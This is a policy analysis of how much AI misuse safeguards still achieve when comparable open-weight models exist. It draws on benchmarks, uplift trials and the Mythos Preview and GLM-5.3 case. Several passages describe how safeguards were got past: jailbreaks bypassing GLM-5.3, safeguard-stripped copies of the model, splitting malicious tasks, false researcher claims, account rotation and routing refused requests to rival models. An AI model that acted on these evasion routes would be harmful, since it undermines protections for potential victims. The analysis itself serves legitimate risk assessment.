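| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in hacking, but it scored little more than a third as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate that safeguards on Opus 4.8 would still have kept 44% of their effect, and restrictions on Mythos Preview 63%. This assumes that ExploitBench scores equal real chances of success, that ordinary tools never work, and that every blocked person switches to GLM-5.2. The scores only approximate those chances, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial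 progress and a real attack involves much more than an exploit.

The gap also depends on how hard the misuse is. On CAISI's scale, a model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) of solving any given task. The next table applies this to an easy, a moderately hard and a very hard task, again assuming that ordinary tools never work and everyone switches.

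| Success with the better model | Success with a model 400 points lower | Share of the safeguards' effect that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 8% |
| 50% | 9% | 82% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |

So with the same gap in ability, safeguards can be nearly useless against easy misuse but keep most of their effect against the hardest kinds. This follows from the statistical model, which may not describe real attacks, but it is a reason to doubt any claim that an alternative is "comparable" unless the claim specifies the tasks.

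### Further training to estimate the worst case

The comparisons above test open-weight models more or less as their developers released them. A capable attacker could train one further, first to stop it refusing and then to make it better at a dangerous task. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much more capable this training would make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could retrain an existing one. They then retrained the model themselves with OpenAI's own methods, producing one version for biology and one for hacking.

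The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model. In biology they used a version of o3 that answers every request, to represent an attacker who has got past its safeguards.

Retraining made a substantial difference in biology, partly because the model no longer refused. On OpenAI's own four tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On another set of tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included in those tests.

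Retraining barely helped with hacking. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

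OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the comparison informed the decision to release. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests.

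Only the second question is about marginal risk over existing models. The first uses a threshold that stays the same when rivals release new models, so OpenAI did not rely on the comparison alone. Wallace and colleagues argue that developers need both a fixed threshold and a comparison with existing models, because small increases from successive releases can add up.

OpenAI's study retrained gpt-oss to test its worst case but did not retrain the rival models it was compared with. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds, which errs on the side of caution when a company is deciding whether to release a model. The same design would also exaggerate the value of a safeguard, because it understates what a determined attacker could do with the other models.

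### Trials with people

A model's test score does not show what a person can do with the model, because people may ask the wrong questions, fail to notice mistakes, or lack the manual skill to follow good advice. The main trials that measure people's performance directly are in biology.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices problems to solve on a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long task, either with AI or without. The problems came from eight benchmarks, with time limits of up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025 together. Those working without AI could use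 the internet, but not the AI summaries in search results or any other AI.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

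AI gave no advantage on one of the eight benchmarks, a virology design task in which every participant received the key research paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed most of the searching, which would mean that part of AI's value on the other benchmarks came from finding the right source. They also found that the models alone often did better than novices using them. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The safeguards of mid-2025 may therefore have blocked so few people on these tasks that access to a rival model would have barely reduced their effect.

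*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory how much AI helps novices. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and 76 to work without it. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

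The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other group could use search engines, scientific papers and YouTube, but the researchers blocked AI tools on the group's devices and on the network.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) did so. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

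These results are compatible with different conclusions because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI lowers success) to 2.6.

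Participants' comments and behavior help explain the small effect. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for assembling DNA. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

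Both trials used AI models from about the same period, yet AI roughly quadrupled the odds of a right answer on computer-based tasks and had a much smaller and less certain effect on laboratory work. Biology test scores are therefore a poor guide to practical success, for both the developer's model and the alternative. A gap of several points between two models on a virology test may make no noticeable difference to a novice working in a lab. Hacking tests are probably a better guide, because the model can do much of the work itself on a computer.

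Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in the acquisition of biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to apply a stricter safety standard to Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier trials of this kind were extremely small, with as few as eight to ten participants, so one or two unusually able people could change the result.

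### Comparison groups with another AI model

The comparison groups in both 2026 trials had the internet without AI, so the trials estimate p, the chance of success with the model, and r, the chance with ordinary tools. They don't estimate q, the chance with the best alternative model. They also don't isolate one company's contribution, because the AI groups could use several companies' models. If Anthropic had withdrawn from the laboratory trial, participants would still have had Google's and OpenAI's models.

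The error can be large. In the computer-based trial, accuracy was about 17% with AI and 5% without. If an open-weight model would have given 15%, and 60% of blocked people switched to it, a safeguard that blocked everybody would lower average accuracy by 6 points, half of the 12 points that a comparison with web search suggests.

No public biology trial seems to have given its comparison group a rival company's model. A trial that did so would need three groups. The first would have only web search, the second would also have the best open-weight model, and the third would have all of that plus the developer's model without safeguards. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the developer's model adds, including any benefit of using the two models together.

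A trial comparing two good models would have to be large, because the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Detecting a rise half that size would require nearly four times as many people.

It would also have to be fast. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2025 estimate that open-weight models trailed the leading models by about three months in general ability. With that lag, open-weight models would have caught up with the models in the trial before its results came out.

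### A checklist for estimating counterfactual availability

An estimate of how easily people could get the same help elsewhere is more useful if it answers these six questions.

1. Did the testers put equal effort into each model? Effort includes the number of attempts, the tools, the instructions and any further training. If one model got more of it, the estimate should state which one, since that determines the direction of the error. It helps to compare models at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of tokens.

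2. What does the alternative cost to run, and where? The advertised prices in AISI's study are for using a model on a company's servers, where the company may be able to monitor customers. Someone who wants privacy has to run the model independently. CAISI needed powerful data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, so the cheapest way to use an open-weight model may not be the way that avoids all oversight.

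3. How much skill does it take? Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, argue that the largest open-weight models need so much computing and expertise that well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk. But they also point out that one person can strip out a model's safeguards and share the result with many others. An estimate should therefore name the attacker it has in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests six attributes to specify: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

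4. What safeguards remain on the alternative? They can differ between types of request. GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose in CAISI's tests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past this by asking again. An estimate should state whether the testers used the model as released or a version with its refusals removed, which CAISI did not test.

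5. Do would-be misusers know about the alternative? None of the model comparisons above measures this. Download counts are a weak substitute, because they include researchers and businesses and leave out people who use the model through someone else's service. An analyst without evidence should try several values for the share who know of the alternative, and not assume that it is 100%.

6. When did the testers run the comparison, and on which versions? In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack on which GLM-5.2 later stalled. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models had solved a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, in every run they completed. Open-weight models had moved on too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*,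 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed-weight models on 3 December. An estimate from July could be wrong in either direction by the end of the year, so a developer who relies on one to weaken a safeguard should repeat it first.

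## What happened after an open-weight model approached a restricted one?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was unusually good at building exploits. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that was almost as good at building them. Premise 1 of the argument against safeguards, that a comparable model is available elsewhere, had gone from false to nearly true. The case offers some evidence of what a restriction achieves while it lasts and how much of its effect remains afterward.

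### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on sale. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave selected organizations access for defensive use and offered up to $100 million in credit to pay for it.

Anthropic's reason was a jump in ability. Its previous model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "in a different league". In May, Anthropic reported the model's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview reached the top outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, for 21 of them. Only one other model on the scoreboard reached that outcome, for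 two flaws and with the help of proprietary software.

In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI attributed part of the impression that the two models were similarly capable to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

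The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organizations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

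How long a restriction can work differs between the two skills. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in July that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, already matched Mythos at finding bugs. For finding bugs, the restriction may have preserved a lead of little more than two months.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and during the delay it gave access only to selected security partners. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the last of these protections is in the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it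 could not control how people would use or modify the model after its release.

Z.ai argued that good defensive tools should not belong to a few closed companies, and that developers of open-source software and small security teams needed them too. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Z.ai's argument is a reasonable objection to a scheme like Glasswing, which helps only the organizations that Anthropic picks.

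*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the weights in late August under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change them with almost no conditions. By then Anthropic had a newer, stronger restricted model, Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test based on known vulnerabilities, and 54.4% and 78.0% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up with Mythos 5 on the first test but was still well behind at building exploits.

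### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic published its own analysis twelve days later in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 built a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). The total of 410 would match ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance.

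They also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Safeguards that fail 64% of the time give little protection because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed about 95% of the time. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report, adds that versions with the safeguards removed were already circulating online.

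Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the results support Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, but other testers came to similar conclusions about GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the 13 simulated multi-stage attacks it was given by the security company Irregular. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as the previous GLM model, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

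Irregular's test also suggests that a gap remained on longer attacks. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview as completing 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark. GLM-5.3 completed only three of the 13 scenarios, so its average could have been at most 23%, even if it had succeeded on every run of those three. This comparison assumes that both models faced the same scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

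Irregular found a reason to be cautious about tests of how well models find flaws, too. It planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the correct version can spot an alteration without knowing much about security, so a high score may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed-weight models.

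### Working attacks on Firefox

A benchmark made of known flaws can't show whether a model threatens software people use now. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this for Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. When developers of an open-source browser fix a flaw, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update. The researchers asked GLM-5.3 to use such fixes to attack the current release of Firefox in an offline copy of a realistic environment.

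It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October.

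The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and building the environment, or at least $17,000 per version. An attacker starting from nothing would face some of that cost, but a group that had already paid it could keep attacking new versions for about $1,000 each.

Hosting companies are among the few who can still monitor how an open-weight model is used, but the ones running GLM-5.3 for the researchers, including Z.ai, did not block any of this work. The researchers described it as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would.

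Similar attacks on Chrome all failed, after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that attacks might still succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. According to Le Fil IA, Anthropic reported that Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Both results can be right. If Anthropic's test began with a description of a known flaw, as ExploitBench does, the task was much easier than attacking the latest release.

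The experiment shows what GLM-5.3 can do but not how much it adds, because Ament and colleagues did not repeat it with other models. They argue that few attackers could previously exploit newly released fixes, because the work took either considerable time and skill or special access to a leading model. If so, GLM-5.3's release let more people do it. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from open-weight models overall.

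### What the restriction bought

The simplest way to value a restriction that will eventually lose its effect is to multiply two quantities:

harm prevented = h × L

The total harm a restriction prevents is h × L, where h is the harm it prevents per month while nobody can get a comparable model elsewhere, and L is the capability lag in months. L was about 4.7 months, from 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. If restricting Mythos Preview prevented ten serious intrusions a month (a made-up number), it would have prevented about 47 in total. At the same rate, Z.ai's own two-week delay would have prevented about five.

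Two objections commentators raised in the spring fit this formula. In May, a columnist in Lawfare, which covers national security law, doubted whether holding back such models for 90 days would achieve much, since the advance was smaller than it seemed. That is an argument that h was low. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren took it to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep these abilities from malicious actors, which is an argument that L was short or already over.

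The formula treats the end of the lag as a sudden drop, but open-weight models caught up in steps. CAISI measured a score of 32% on ExploitBench for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July. Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% in CAISI's tests. Using the calculation from earlier sections, and assuming that ordinary tools never work, the restriction would have kept these shares of its effect:

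| Best open-weight model | ExploitBench score | Share kept if everyone switches | Share kept if 60% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (released in June) | 21.4% | 63% | 78% |
| Kimi K3 (tested in July) | 32% | 44% | 66% |
| GLM-5.3 (released in August) | 54.4% | 5% | 43% |

The last score comes from figures published at GLM-5.3's launch, and small differences in how testers run the benchmark could change the result. Using Anthropic's count of 50 successes against 56 would give 11% instead of 5%. Either way, the restriction's remaining effect after August depends almost entirely on how many misusers switch. If 60% switch, the restriction in the example would still prevent about four intrusions a month.

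The formula also leaves out the lasting benefit of fixing flaws. Once a developer fixes a flaw and users install the update, no model can exploit that flaw on their machines. Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software and describe this as a head start for defenders. A fuller formula would be h × L + F, where F is the later harm these fixes prevent.

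F is probably much smaller than 10,000 suggests. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and a fix protects only the computers it's installed on. Defenders might also have found some of the flaws with older models, as the curl example suggests, and attackers might never have found others. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where to look, as in the Firefox experiment. A head start helps most when defenders can distribute fixes quickly, and Ament and colleagues doubt that even the weekly updates of Firefox and Chrome are fast enough.

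### The October disclosures

In October, software companies and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions flaws in GitLab, where programmers store code, and a flaw known as PHP2Shell. Incident responders were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert calls this the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialize.

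The timing is consistent with GLM-5.3 having contributed, since its weights had been public for one to two months. But the rise in serious vulnerabilities had started by April, when the models best at building exploits were closed-weight. Closed-weight models had also improved since then, and companies were spending more on looking for flaws, so the graph's rise from April to October doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

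Disclosures are also a poor measure of harm. If defenders use AI to find twice as many flaws, disclosures double even if the number of attacks stays the same. Researchers would need to count attacks to test Chmura's April prediction that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that users had not yet patched. Theft is a more direct measure of harm, but Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being robbed, so one more case is weak evidence of AI's effect.

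Connecting a particular attack to GLM-5.3 would take evidence from the attack itself, such as traces of the model in the attackers' tools. Investigators can sometimes find such traces. In the week of GLM-5.3's announcement, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But someone who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no record with its developer, so many uses would go unnoticed. The October events and the lack of confirmed cases therefore don't establish how much harm GLM-5.3 caused, if any.

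The Lawfare column had suggested gathering data on how many previously unknown flaws each new model finds, how severe they are, whether companies fix them, and what people can find with older and open-weight models. The results from older and open-weight models would be a comparison group, which the October figures lack.

### Would an open-weight Mythos in April have been "fine"?

A few weeks before the October surge, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected an open-weight Mythos to cause more incidents, but by speeding up existing trends rather than suddenly raising the level of risk. Lambert wrote that people who warned of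 crippled infrastructure had in effect made a testable prediction, which looked likely to fail.

Lambert had been sceptical of such warnings since the spring. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert's April article for Interconnects, criticized earlier alarms about open models but conceded that a model at Mythos's level was a harder case.

The warnings varied. Anthropic wrote in April that the consequences of such abilities spreading to careless actors "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", a prediction Lambert considers more reasonable. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worried more about models that criminals could run in private than about a closed one under its developer's control. Saxe expected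 privately run models to transform criminal hacking by helping with many stages of the work.

On 30 October, after the surge, Lambert partly revised the claim. Lambert still stood by most of it, but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also gave more credit to the people who had warned of a new period of instability. The Firefox experiment did not change Lambert's mind about the larger danger, because an exploit is only one step in doing harm, and an attacker with a working one still has to get people to visit the right page.

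Events after August are weak evidence about what would have happened if an open-weight Mythos had been released in April. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to find flaws and had known for as long that such models were coming. An open-weight Mythos would have reached attackers and defenders on the same day. A calm autumn could have meant either that Anthropic's fears were exaggerated or that the head start had worked. Lambert's argument would be stronger with evidence that the fixes made during those months had little effect.

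Lambert and Anthropic also disagree less than their language suggests. If an open-weight Mythos would only have accelerated what was coming anyway, releasing it in April would have brought the extra incidents forward by about 4.7 months. That is the h × L of the earlier calculation, and the dispute is mostly about the size of h. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander makes the related argument that criminal hacking with open models may cost billions of dollars, but the damage will be visible, so society can respond when it appears rather than preventing it all in advance. This is a reason to tolerate some harm, but a developer deciding whether to keep a safeguard still has to estimate how much harm there would be.

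### What developers did with their own safeguards

In the two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not seem to have announced looser cyber safeguards because of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to require organizations to register to use the models most capable of building exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this requirement with Z.ai's temporary limits. Google does not appear to have announced any change to its safeguards.

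Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its specialized security model, more permissive and more capable. The report came almost two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the change can't have been a response to that model. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art.

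Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion to that of the four-step argument. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that they can help defenders too. But they treat GLM-5.3's weak safeguards as the problem, because that weakness significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and they contrast them with Claude's stronger ones. They do not estimate how much harm Claude's safeguards still prevent now that attackers have GLM-5.3.

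Restrictions on Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest model, would have kept more of their effect than restrictions on Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, so restrictions on Mythos 5 would have kept 30% of their effect even if every blocked person had switched to GLM-5.3. An open-weight model that catches up with a restricted model weakens the case for restricting that model, but the restricted model's developer may already have a better one.

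Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. It had the most obvious excuse not to, because GLM-5.3, from its open-weight competitor Z.ai, was already public when Moonshot released its model on 23 October.

Unlike a filter, this kind of safeguard stays in place when people download the weights. But based on early results, Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might still be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they had tested. If so, its release added to what attackers could do with open-weight models, though probably less than it would have without the removal.

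## Do people who are blocked move to another model?

Someone blocked by a developer can give up, use ordinary tools instead, switch to another model, or keep trying to get past the safeguards. The displacement share counts only those who switch to another model. It matters most when the other model is nearly as good, as GLM-5.3 was compared with Mythos Preview.

Nobody seems to have measured the share of blocked people who move to another AI model. Developers' misuse reports describe what some people did after a refusal or a ban, and researchers in suicide prevention and criminology have studied a similar question for decades.

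### Five steps to another model

To switch models, a person has to learn that an alternative exists and decide that it is good enough to be worth the trouble. They need hardware that can run it or a company that will host it, and they have to set it up. They also need skills that a polished product would have made unnecessary. For example, a commercial coding assistant can already read files, run programs and correct its own mistakes, but someone who downloads a bare model has to add those functions.

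Two of Williams and colleagues' three conditions, awareness and low switching costs, address much the same issues. They doubt that the awareness condition holds, because misusers may not know which model would help them most and may choose a famous but less capable one. If its developer then weakens its safeguards, those people get help they would not have looked for elsewhere. They think switching costs are probably low in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one could be relatively expensive because it takes computing resources and technical work.

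Cheap hosting weakens that exception. People can pay a company to run an open-weight model for them, which was much cheaper than Opus at the prices AISI used. They need only an account and a way to pay. Many hosts accept requests in the same format as the large closed services, so adapting an existing program can take minutes. The hosts that ran GLM-5.3 for Ament and colleagues also didn't block their work on Firefox attacks.

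The next table uses made-up numbers to show how the steps combine. Each percentage is the share of people who complete a step after completing the ones above it.

| Step | Running the model on one's own hardware | Using a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Learns that an alternative exists | 80% | 80% |
| Judges it good enough | 75% | 75% |
| Obtains hardware or a host | 40% | 95% |
| Sets it up | 60% | 95% |
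| Supplies the missing skill | 70% | 80% |
| Completes all five | 10% | 43% |

In this example, hosting more than quadruples the share of people who get through every step. Over half still drop out, even though no single step stops more than a quarter of them. At the last step, an analyst can count a person who switches but lacks the skill to do well with the new model as not having switched, or as having switched with a low chance of success, but not as both.

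The steps also get easier when one person completes them for many others. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, studied "uncensored" language models, which are open models retrained, merged or compressed until they produce harmful content. They found criminals on underground forums sharing techniques and scripts for building cheap substitutes for the malicious AI services that other criminals sell. A newcomer who finds such a script both learns of the alternative and gets help setting it up.

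### What people did after a refusal or a ban

The most detailed accounts of switching are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's customers disliked refusals, so its developer had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

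After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform then began sending biology questions directly to more permissive models, and its developer wrote a test that failed if a sensitive question reached Claude. The displacement share for those questions was close to 100%, and one programmer had spared every customer the work of switching. The case shows how easily determined users can switch, but it does not show how a would-be attacker behaves, because Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

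Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, also switched models. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect hacking-related answers from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to train its own model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.ai gave up on Fable. Its employees moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

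In a third case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user also claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and there is no evidence that either model replaced ChatGPT in planning this campaign. The planners may have written the plan themselves. The campaign achieved little; the most popular image OpenAI found had 108 views.

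Some people move to a worse model from the same company. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. The safeguard kept much of its effect because these models were less capable.

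Other users asked for something less harmful. A Russian-speaking operator who produced propaganda in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. A person who settles for a less harmful version has neither switched models nor given up, so counting only the people who switched misses this benefit of refusing.

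### Persistence with guarded models

Many misusers keep using the model with safeguards. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. An Iranian group had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, then got further by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Google describes people who told its Gemini model that they were security researchers or students in a hacking competition. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* mentions a study of terrorist groups that got around the safeguards of commercial chatbots to plan attacks.

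Criminals also work hard to get access to closed models. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only API keys (codes that give a program access to a paid service) stolen from other customers. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Another group sold discounted "Claude" access that secretly ran on a different model, a fraud that worked only because people wanted Claude in particular.

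Xanthorox, a criminal service, advertised itself as a private AI that ran on its own machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google found it used several commercial products, including Gemini. Even a seller that advertised independence from the big companies had found it easier to get around their safeguards than to run an open-weight model.

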